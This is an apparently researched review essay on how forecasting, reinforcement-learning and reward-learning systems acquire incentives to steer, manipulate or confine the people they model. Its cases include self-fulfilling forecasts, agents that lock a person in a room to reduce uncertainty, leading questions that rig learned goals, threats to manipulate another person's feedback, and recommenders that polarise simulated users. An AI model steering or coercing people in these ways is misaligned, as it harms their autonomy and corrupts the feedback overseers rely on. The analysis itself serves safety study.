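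*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* raises a similar worry with a thought experiment. A language model is asked to name a promising material for solar cells, then immediately trained on articles about whatever it names. In the example, articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while articles about hematite are clear. A model that looks ahead might answer "hematite" partly because the clearer articles that follow would make the text as a whole more plausible.

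A commenter, interstice, objected that this is a mistake in reasoning. If the model expects to answer "pyrite", it should expect confusing articles about pyrite, and should not become less confident in that answer because they are confusing. The author agreed but replied that a system built from rules of thumb might make the mistake anyway, much as people reject an argument because they dislike its conclusion. That is possible, but saying that some systems might make this error is a weaker claim than saying that training rewards steering. The post left testing whether language models do this as an open exercise.

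### What training on a fixed record rewards

Interstice's other objection was more general. When a program predicts the wrong word, training adjusts it to give the correct word a higher probability. Training never compares whole futures and favours the predictable ones. The program's predictions can't change a record of the past, so training doesn't reward influence.

The commuter shows what this leaves out. Write f(p) for the probability that she takes the bus after seeing forecast p, and f′(p) for how strongly she responds to a small change in it. As p rises, the expected loss changes at the rate

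2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) is ordinary forecasting error, and the rest comes from her response to the forecast. Training on last year's trips includes only the error, because a new forecast can't alter an old trip. This training stops at the honest forecast of 0.6, where the error is zero. At that forecast, the response part is −0.2f′(0.6), which is negative if a higher forecast makes her more likely to take the bus. A training method that includes her response will then push the forecast above 0.6, however weak the response is.

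The fixed-record reply is right about what training rewards, but it doesn't establish what the program will do once people start reading its forecasts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. The record also includes many people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and a language model may learn to imitate that reasoning. The program's behaviour when its forecasts can affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises from its training.

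Their example is a model that learns from old share prices and then forecasts next year's. If its users trade on the forecasts and the model takes this into account, it might predict a fall that causes itself by leading them to sell. Even a model optimising only for the accuracy of a single forecast would have an incentive to favour outcomes that are very likely once it has announced them. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this could favour outcomes in which people die, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People might refuse to act on a forecast that looks terrible, but then the model would favour predictable futures that only look good. Refusing can also be against each person's interest, since any shareholder who hears that the price will fall is better off selling.

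They claim only that it is plausible that models will generally try to maximise accuracy in this way, and that it would be dangerous. This possibility is a reason for caution about systems that can reason about their own effects, but it is much weaker evidence than an objective that directly rewards steering.

### When the data are live

The reply no longer applies to a system that learns from people who have seen its forecasts. How badly the reply fails depends on how the system updates. Treutlein and Hudson work this out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* for a program that forecasts a single yes-or-no event.

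Suppose the assistant corrects its forecast slightly each evening towards what the commuter did that day. The forecast may have affected her trip, but the correction treats the trip as given and leaves out the response part of the slope. In machine-learning software, programmers do this with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant. Treutlein and Hudson show that, with a suitable score, such a method is in equilibrium only at forecasts that come true. Among these, it doesn't favour the ones that make people easier to predict. Where it ends up depends on its starting point and the details of the method.

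Ordinary online updating still doesn't reward steering, but it can lock in an influence that nobody chose. For the commuter, a forecast of 0.6 would prove accurate if the assistant made it, and so would one of 0.95. An assistant that happens to start at 0.9 could drift to 0.95 and stay there, with her later trips confirming the forecast. If she also tends to follow suggestions that are easy to act on, those will come true most often and the updates will keep them. Her days could become steadily more regular without any part of the system aiming at that.

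Reinforcement learning on live outcomes rewards steering. Policy gradients, a common method, try out different forecasts and make those that scored well more likely. Q-learning, another method, estimates the score that each forecast earns. Both judge a forecast by what happened after the program made it, so they favor the prompt, which has a loss of 0.0475, over the alternative, which has a loss of 0.24. Training the program to optimize only its next score does not prevent this, because the commuter responds before the score arrives.

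Selection among deployed models has the same effect, even when each model's training ignores its influence on outcomes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if no amount of training would lead a learner to show the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, and revealed otherwise. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the learner is scored in the same way.

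In one test, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step and so easier to predict. Programs with ordinary training almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often came to predict more than 0.5. Each was still trained only to reduce its current error, but those that happened to make their later predictions easier scored better and were kept.

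In another test, an agent can give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step, although its objective counts only the current step. Population-based training often led agents to make this trade. Q-learning also did so in three of five runs, without any selection. The Q-learning agent usually repeats its last action, so the point from one sacrifice tends to arrive while it is making the next, and it wrongly credits the point to the later sacrifice.

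Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. Seeing an article makes a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and it changed users' interests faster and further. Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra influence. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, though below 60% they changed users less. The simulated users change by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change, but it does suggest that a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

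A company can do this kind of selection without any special algorithm. It might train two models on last year's trips, show each to half of its users, and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. Training rewarded neither model for influencing users, but if one happens to word its forecasts in a way that prompts users to act on them, the comparison will favour it. Anyone auditing a forecaster should therefore ask how the company chose the model as well as how the company trained it.

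### Changing people and learning about them

By steering people, a forecaster can lower its loss while making its data a worse guide to people it hasn't steered. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn from a sample of people who react to its predictions. For example, a navigation company might test a new model on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it as they change their routes, and then release it to the whole Bay Area.

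They prove an upper limit on how much worse such a model can do on the original population than the best model available. Part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, as in ordinary statistics. The part due to people's reactions is proportional to

(m/n)^(1/k) × ([ε(1 + L)]^(T−1) − 1) / (ε(1 + L) − 1).

Here n is the number of people in the sample, m is the largest number who change in any round, and T is the number of times the company trains the model. The number ε measures how strongly behaviour responds, L measures how strongly the fitted model responds to changes in the data, and k depends on how we measure the distance between two patterns of behaviour. If ε(1 + L) is above 1, this part grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. If a fixed share of people react, it doesn't shrink to zero, however large the sample.

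Rodemann and colleagues call this the trade-off between changing and learning. The more people a model changes, the less it can reliably learn from them about everyone else. A similar limit applies when the whole population also reacts to the predictions. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population, as would happen if drivers in San Francisco followed the app and made it look accurate while drivers elsewhere did the opposite of what it predicted.

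Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded respect. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed data would do at most 0.3 nats (a unit like the bit) worse on the population than on its training data. This is a loose guarantee, since a coin-toss forecast loses only 0.69 nats. About 0.29 of the 0.3 comes from the 3% who changed. The case is only an illustration because a real application would need a record of past predictions, which these data lack, so the changes may have had other causes. In a partly simulated version, the researchers assigned between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training courses and assumed that every course led to a job. The guarantee got weaker as the share assigned to courses rose.

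These results put an upper limit on the error. They don't prove that the error must grow whenever a model changes more people, and a model with exact information about how people react could do better. The proofs also require a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the loss in training large neural networks generally isn't. Still, the trade-off seems likely to hold more widely, because changing people in unknown ways is unlikely to reliably make them more representative of everyone else.

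In practice, this means keeping the model fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how many people will react. The older data also matters for the commuter because, after a year of prompts, the assistant's log shows her taking the bus on 95 days in 100, and only the older record shows that she used to take it on 60.

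## Rewards for a predictable world

A forecaster may learn to steer people because steering happens to improve its score. Some researchers have rewarded agents directly for low uncertainty, hoping they would explore their surroundings and learn useful skills before anyone gave them a task. An animal that digs a burrow makes a place where little unexpected happens, and an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise might learn to do something similar.

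### The goat and the fence

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, imagine an agent outdoors with some trees, a goat and changing weather. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent no longer knows where the goat is. The agent's next action depends on which kind of uncertainty its reward penalises.

If the reward penalises unpredictable observations, the agent can go somewhere with nothing to see, such as a dark room, and stay there. If the reward penalises uncertainty about the state of the world at each moment, and that world contains a goat, the agent has to find the goat. But it has no reason to interfere with a goat that walks the same circuit every day. Rhinehart and colleagues used a stricter objective, which penalises the entropy of the agent's average belief over the whole episode. To lower it, the agent first finds the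 goat, then builds a fence around it, and finally builds a house to shelter itself from changes in the weather.

The mathematics shows why looking is not enough. Let qₜ be the agent's belief at step t, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of the world, and let q̄ be the average of these beliefs over the episode. Then

H(q̄) = average of H(qₜ) + average of KL(qₜ ‖ q̄).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the agent's uncertainty at a typical moment, which the agent can reduce by looking. The second term measures how much the agent's belief changes during the episode. Once the agent knows where the goat is at every moment, it can lower the second term only by making the goat move less.

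Suppose the commuter took the bus on every wet day and the train on every dry one. An assistant that knew the weather would have no uncertainty about her choice on any day. Its average belief over the year would still be half bus and half train, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Under this objective, the assistant gains from making her travel the same way every day, even though it already predicts her perfectly.

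### What the trained agents did

Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds, using only images and giving no reward for completing a task. One world had an empty room next to a room with two moving particles. The agent saw only the squares around it and could stop a particle permanently by tagging it. The researchers compared several rewards, with three training runs for each.

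| What the agent's reward favoured | Particles stopped | Particles in view |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that stays close to its average | 95% | 66% |
| Gaining information about the current state | 0% | 55% |
| Unsurprising observations | 25% | 27% |
| Certainty at each moment | 6% | 1% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 61% | 28% |
| Nothing (a script with full information) | 98% | 91% |

The agent that sought information watched the particles and left them alone. The one that sought unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room and stopped fewer particles than random actions did. The certainty reward should have led its agent to look for the particles, but the agent almost never had one in view. So we can't reliably tell what an agent will learn from its reward alone.

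The most successful reward was the equation's second term with a minus sign, −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄). To encourage exploration, Rhinehart and colleagues left out the penalty on momentary uncertainty. A reward that included both terms stopped only 50% of the particles.

In a larger version with five particles, their main method stopped 58% of them, compared with 27% for random actions and 89% for the script. They also tried the method in a shooting game where monsters approach from all sides. The agent killed an average of 28.2 monsters per game, while an agent trained on the game's own score killed 28.0 and random actions killed 14.2. The agent wasn't rewarded for kills, but killing monsters made the game more predictable because dead monsters don't move.

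These worlds were small, and particles don't make plans. Rhinehart and colleagues did not test the method on people or animals, but they warn that an agent around living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty. They also warn that several robots using the method in one place would likely learn to trap or disable one another.

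### A person in two rooms

The exception for cooperation is narrow. Suppose a person takes the goat's place and moves between two rooms for ten steps, choosing a room at random each time. The agent's reward falls by 1 for each bit of uncertainty about where she is at each step, and by 0.2 for each action the agent takes.

| Plan | Cost of actions | Cost of uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
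| Lock the door without looking | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Look at every step | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Look once and lock the door | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Agree that she announces each move | 0.2 | 10r | 0.2 + 10r |

Here r is the uncertainty, in bits per step, that remains after her announcement. The agent does better by locking her in than with the agreement once r exceeds 0.02. If her announcements are wrong once in 500 steps, r is about 0.021, which is above that threshold.

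More time together makes this worse. Over n steps, with a penalty of c per action, locking the door is the agent's better option once r exceeds c/n. Over a thousand steps the limit is 0.0002 bits, which hardly anyone could stay under. An agent that planned for only one step would have no reason to lock the door, since the penalty would be 0.2 for looking and 0.4 for looking and locking.

The example assumes that looking always reveals her room, that the lock holds, and that she doesn't become unpredictable in other ways, such as by breaking a window. It also assumes that the agreement takes a single action and that the agent can trade effort against uncertainty at a fixed rate. The most important assumption is that the agent receives no penalty for confining her. With a penalty of more than 0.16 per step for keeping her locked in, even constant looking would be better for the agent than locking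 her in.

The example is also more lenient than the objective of Rhinehart and colleagues, because it penalizes only uncertainty at each step. Even if she announced every move perfectly, the agent's average belief would be split evenly between the rooms, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent were penalized for that entropy once, at the end, its penalty would be 1.2 under the agreement and still 0.4 for locking, so it would lock in even an honest and perfectly reliable person.

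### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes the brain as a prediction machine. Researchers also use it to build artificial agents. Such an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations, and it favours plans with a low expected free energy. For a plan π and one future step, this is

G(π) = KL(Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))].

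Here o is an observation and s is a hidden state. Q(o|π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan π, and P(o) expresses the agent's preferences over observations as probabilities. The first term, risk, measures the gap between these distributions. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. It is high where the agent's sensors are unreliable.

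Maisto and colleagues call risk the pragmatic part and ambiguity the epistemic part, meaning the part concerned with knowledge. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* divides the same quantity differently:

G(π) = E[−log P(o)] − expected information gain.

The first term is lower when the agent expects observations it prefers. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's belief about the hidden state. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the two versions of G are equal.

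The second version shows how information-seeking enters the objective, and the first shows how control does. P(o) has the form of a forecast, but the agent doesn't revise it when events turn out differently. Instead, the agent acts to make its observations match P(o).

Take a household robot and a person who is equally likely to be in the living room or the bedroom. The robot can use a blurred camera, which identifies her room correctly three times in four, or a perfect one. It can also shut her in the living room. The table gives G in bits, with no penalty for taking actions.

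| Plan | Robot prefers to see her in the living room (0.9 to 0.1) | Robot prefers both rooms equally (0.5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her free, blurred camera | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| Leave her free, clear camera | 0.74 | 0 |
| Shut her in the living room, clear camera | 0.15 | 1 |

With either preference, the robot scores better with the clear camera. In this example, it also scores better by shutting her in, but only when the preference for the living room exceeds 0.8. With equal preferences, shutting her in lowers its score by one bit, because the robot would then see her in only one room.

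This makes active inference different from minimising entropy alone, and somewhat safer if the preferences allow for how people live. But it also means that safety depends on how the preferences are written. A designer may write that the person should nearly always be in the living room, meaning only that she is usually there, but the robot would treat it as a goal.

According to a related argument in the active inference literature, an agent that keeps its observations unsurprising also limits disorder in the world around it. Rhinehart and colleagues object that the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one match between states and observations. This assumption fails for any robot with a limited view. If its camera faces a wall, for example, a person can move around behind it without changing the picture.

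### When active inference agents cooperate

Supporters can point to simulations in which these agents cooperate without any instruction to be helpful. In the one described earlier, a leader took a longer route so that its partner could infer the goal. Maisto and colleagues also simulated two agents with no leader. Both started equally unsure whether the pair should press red or blue, and each updated its belief by watching where the other went. Their beliefs soon converged on one colour, and from then on they almost always succeeded.

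The researchers then removed the information that an agent's position gives about its goal. Performance dropped sharply and the agents kept switching colours, although they still learned after each round whether they had succeeded. Inference about the partner was clearly useful, but the agents could succeed only by pressing the same button, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* tests agents with separate goals. Two agents on a three-by-three grid have to swap corners, and they get stuck permanently if they enter the same square. Without a model of each other's beliefs, both head through the centre and collide. When one has such a model, it expects the other to take the centre and goes around. In a second task, both agents know about one apple. The agent with the model expects the other to go for that one, so it searches elsewhere and finds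 another.

The planning agent's score contains only its own preferences, even though both results look considerate. It uses the other agent's preferences to predict what that agent will do. It goes around the centre because a collision would keep it from its own goal, and it leaves the known apple because it expects to arrive too late. The experiments also gave it the other agent's goals in advance, and the paper reports no statistics over repeated runs and no task in which the agents' goals directly conflict.

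### Prediction without concern

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when goals do conflict. Its agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

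Each agent chose its action by a weighted sum:

G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other).

In this study, G(self) and G(other) are the negatives of the two players' expected payoffs. λ is the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only its partner. Albarracin and colleagues call this weight empathy, though they don't mean shared feeling. Agents could also learn about their partner from its past moves, including how much weight it gave to others. When learning was on, G included a bonus for information about the partner's weight.

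If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating improves the weighted payoff by

5λ − p − 1.

For a selfish agent this is −(1 + p), which is negative whatever the partner does. A better model of the partner improves the agent's estimate of p, but no value of p makes cooperation the better choice in that round. When λ is above 0.4, cooperation is the better choice for every p.

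In the simulations too, learning about a partner didn't replace giving weight to its welfare. Two selfish agents that learned about each other both cooperated in an average of 0% of rounds over 25 runs. Pairs that learned the same way but gave each other's welfare a weight (λ) of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning did help a little when an agent gave its partner some weight. For example, when one agent's λ was 0.4 and its partner's was 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%.

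That weight left agents open to abuse. An agent with λ at 0.6 earned 4.99 points less per round than a selfish partner, almost the largest gap possible. Against a program that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because it had no way to lower λ. The selfish agents took advantage of a partner that would have cooperated anyway, so they didn't have to steer it.

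The main comparison used agents that looked only one round ahead, which limits what we can conclude from it. Albarracin and colleagues also tried agents with λ at 0.3 against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agents' cooperation from 47.0% to 94.7%.

Even a purely selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat if it predicts the strategy correctly and looks two rounds ahead. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent makes a new plan each round, so it keeps putting off the defection. Selfish foresight can therefore produce cooperation, but only with a partner that notices mistreatment and can respond to it, unlike a commuter who doesn't know that the app has hidden the trains.

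### Rewards for influence

Other researchers reward influence directly, usually to help agents coordinate. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent when its action changes what other agents do. The agent estimates how a partner is likely to respond to the action it took, then compares this with the partner's average response across all the actions it might have taken. The reward is the divergence between the two, and its long-run average is the number of bits of information that the agent's action provides about the partner's.

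Suppose the assistant hides the train times on a random half of days, and the commuter takes the bus on 99% of those days and 50% of the others. By this measure, the assistant's influence averages 0.28 bits a day. As with forecast scores, the assistant would earn the same reward by sending true strike notices that had the same effect.

If the assistant hid the times every day, the influence reward would drop to zero, because the assistant's action would never vary. A reward for a predictable world would be highest in that case, because the commuter is most predictable when the times are always hidden. So an influence reward gives the agent no reason to keep someone locked in one room, but it does give the agent a reason to make her go wherever it chooses, which is not much better for her.

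An agent can also earn reward for changing beliefs. If the reward depends only on how far a belief moves, and not on whether the belief is true, the agent earns as much for a convincing lie as for a convincing fact. Strouse and colleagues used a reward that makes an agent's goal easier to infer. This reward is safer in this respect because it measures real information about the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal is good for the observer, or that the observer can do anything about it.

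*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) adds a reward for an agent that leads its partner towards a stable strategy, because a fixed strategy is easier to learn to work with. In its volleyball example, two players can each go for the ball or leave it to the other. The agent deliberately steps back, and its partner settles into going for the ball. This helps the partner because both want to win the match. The stability reward alone would be just as high if the partner's habit helped only the agent.

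Influence can also arise without a special reward. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) trains an agent to maximize its total reward over repeated interactions with a partner whose strategy changes in response. In one example, an autonomous car first builds trust with a speeding driver, then uses that trust to slow the driver down gradually near traffic or roadworks. Slowing down probably makes the driver safer too. But even with this good purpose, the car's method is manipulation by the disclosure criterion if a driver who knew why the car was building trust would overtake it.

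## Systems that learn what people want

Designers often can't write down what a person wants, so they have the agent learn it from her answers, ratings or choices. This seems safer than rewarding clicks or predictability, because the agent can't find out its goal without her. But if her feedback decides which goal the agent pursues, the agent may gain by changing the feedback.

Suppose the phone assistant now plans the commuter's trips. She wants either a seat or an early arrival, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. It can nearly always find her a seat, which earns 10 points if that is what she wants. It can save her only a minute or two, which earns 1 point if she wants to arrive early. The assistant earns nothing if it pursues the goal she doesn't have.

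She answers truthfully if the assistant asks a neutral question. But if it asks whether she really wants to stand all the way, she says "a seat" whenever she wants one, and also 80% of the time when she would rather arrive early.

| Question | Points if her answer sets the goal | Points if her answer is evidence of an existing wish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leading | 9.1 | 5.1 |

In the middle column, the assistant scores itself by whatever she says. The leading question makes her say "a seat" with probability 0.9, so that question scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1. In the right-hand column, the assistant scores itself by what she wanted before it asked. The leading question scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 there, because it hides most of the cases in which she wanted to arrive early. The assistant has a reason to ask honestly only if its goal doesn't depend on how it asks.

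### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction exact for agents that learn a reward function while they pursue it. Here h is everything that happens in an episode, and P(R | h) is the rule that turns those events into a probability for each reward function R. The agent's policy π affects h, so it may also affect which reward function the agent learns.

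A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onwards. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the result towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. It requires a rule P(R | μ) that links each possible world μ to reward functions, so that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

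In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions can change what it knows about the world, but not which goal belongs to which world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If both parents would give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, asking either one reveals it, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

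Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which parent the child asks.

Keeping the odds even does little to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the opposite side's victory. This leaves the odds of each reward function at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

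The researchers also trained agents in a small grid where an agent loses 0.1 points with each step. Money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each career a probability of one half if it asks neither. A "counterfactual" agent pursues the career the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her. In the table, her answer is the correct goal.

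| What the parents would say | Learning process | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same, either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

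When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking, because until it hears the answer it can take the money and count half of the banker's reward. When the mother would say "banker", the agent walks over to hear an answer it could already predict, because the banker's reward counts in full only after she gives it. The detour loses the agent 0.4 points whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a guaranteed loss on all of them.

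The table judges correctness by the counterfactual agent's own standard, so that agent's advantage is partly built in. The idea is still useful. An agent told to maximise whatever goal an envelope contains in an hour can write that goal itself. If it is instead told to maximise the goal the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new one.

To apply this to the commuter, a designer has to specify how the assistant works out what she would have said without it, which is the same missing baseline as before. She may also change her mind for good reasons after using the assistant, and a goal fixed by her earlier answers would ignore the change. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting her from steering therefore somewhat limits her ability to correct the system.

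In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. This gives the machines a reason to defer to people, who have information about their preferences that the machines lack. However, Russell lists as an open problem how to ensure that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. That incentive may be stronger than the incentive to learn what people already want.

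### Influencing what another agent learns

With several people and several assistants, an agent may also act on one person in order to change what someone else's agent learns. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe a game in which two people, each with an assistant, want vaccines of two types. Someone who gives weight θ to the first type values N₁ vaccines of that type and N₂ of the other at

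θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂.

The assistants don't know these weights. Each person states which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team gives the answer it demands. Her best option is to give in, so her own assistant learns the wrong goal from her and acts on it, even though no one has tampered with its software.

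In an earlier talk, *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (2021), Ward extends the causal-diagram test for incentives to this case. The path must now run from the manipulator's action, through what the other person says and what her assistant then does, to the manipulator's reward. The manipulator's action must also be able to affect her reward.

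The people who give feedback can manipulate the system too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when a system combines many people's preferences, each person may misreport theirs to move the shared policy closer to what they want.

### The shared value prior

Ward and colleagues argue that an agent will manipulate someone's action if influencing it is worth more than observing what the person would have done. When two people with unrelated values each have an assistant, neither assistant can learn what its own user wants from the other person's answer. As a remedy, they propose making the answer informative through a shared value prior, under which each assistant assumes that the two people's weights differ by less than some small number ε.

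In the vaccine game, they find that ε must be at most 1/18. For a person with weight θ, 90 vaccines of the first type are worth 90θ and 90 of the second are worth 90(1 − θ). A mix of 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so it is the best option for anyone whose weight is between 4/9 and 5/9, or within 1/18 of one half. If two people prefer different types, one weight is above one half and the other is below it. If the weights also differ by less than 1/18, both are in that range, and the mix is best for both people.

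The assistant can therefore infer from an honest disagreement that its own user would be better off with the mix. If her weight is 0.52, she gets 50 points from the mix instead of 46.8. The assistant would lose this information by making a threat, so it does better by listening.

The prior fails when people want different things. Suppose the manipulator's user has a weight of 0.9 and the other person 0.2. For the user, 90 vaccines of the first type are worth 81 points and the mix is worth 50. If her assistant has the true weights, the threat is again worth making. If it keeps the false prior, it infers from their disagreement that both are nearly indifferent and makes the mix. Its user then gets 31 points less, although the other person gets 50 instead of 18.

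Ward and colleagues suggest that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because it lets their agents learn more about their own users. But this is true only while the prior is roughly correct. Where values differ sharply, a company that serves one side has a selfish reason to drop the prior, and the other side most needs protection in those cases.

Ward (2022) gives a longer account in a forum post under the same title. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that even a correct prior would help only temporarily. Once an assistant has learned what its user wants, it can learn nothing more from other people's answers, but it still gains as much as before from influencing them. Ward agreed that this was a problem and wasn't sure he endorsed the prior. He suggested keeping the agent uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

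An agent that is unsure what people want may also gather information in unpleasant ways. Ward and colleagues note that a threat may be informative, since the response shows how much someone cares. An agent might also interrogate people to extract as much information as it can.

Ward's post also proves that manipulation can make feedback useless. If a manipulator can make a person behave however it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on her wishes, nobody can infer those wishes from her behaviour. Ward adds that the same is true if an observer doesn't know whether she is being manipulated. This seems too strong, because an observer who thinks manipulation is unlikely can still learn something from what she does.

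### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Russell claims that the algorithms that select content on social media will learn to manipulate people to make their clicks more predictable. In support, he cites a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. The claim is partly about what a reward for clicks encourages and partly about what real platforms do, and the two parts need different evidence.

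A recommender that earns a point per click benefits when users click more, but more clicks don't always make users more predictable. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the recommender nothing. If a user's chance of clicking on a recommended post rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the recommender earns four times as much on average, while the uncertainty about whether she will click roughly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. Further increases make her clicks easier to predict only once the chance is above 0.5.

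A recommender can more easily find something a user will click on if she has one strong interest than if she has many weak ones. Narrowing her interests could therefore raise its reward, which gives a recommender that plans ahead a plausible incentive to do so. However, a reward for clicks favours making her more predictable only if that leads to more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how the incentive arises. A recommendation can change a user's opinions, her opinions affect what she clicks on later, and the system is rewarded for those clicks. They say a system exploits "user tampering" when it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if its recommendations didn't change her preferences.

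Uninfluenceable learning doesn't solve this problem. The child in the earlier example has to learn its goal, but a recommender's goal is fixed, since a click is always worth a point, so it has no estimate of the goal to manipulate. It changes the user, who is part of the world in which it pursues that goal. Removing the incentive to change the user means changing the objective, for instance by penalising shifts in preference.

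### Polarising simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a simple algorithm would learn to tamper with users. Their recommender shows a simulated user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Each post that a left-wing or right-wing user sees from the opposing side tends to raise their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 0.75.

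The recommender learned to work in stages. It spent most of the first quarter of its time with each user identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, though few users clicked on them. By the second half these users had become more partisan, and it showed them posts they agreed with. It gave the centrist user mainly centrist posts, because it had no way to make that user click more. The same stages appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

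A hypothetical example shows how this can produce more clicks. Suppose each opposing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fifth. Four such posts raise it from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. On average, the recommender then gets 0.4 clicks from those four posts and 19.5 from the other 26, which are left-wing, for a total of 19.9. Showing her only left-wing posts would get an average of 12.

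Kasirzadeh and Evans report that a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then keeps to whichever source has done best, earned similar rewards. They take this to show that the recommender learned to polarise users even though policies that don't exploit tampering do about as well. However, about a third of the random posts come from the opposing side, so this alternative also polarises users, though by accident. In the illustration above, three opposing posts are enough to raise the user's chance of clicking to 0.69. The result therefore doesn't show that a recommender could earn as much without changing people's opinions.

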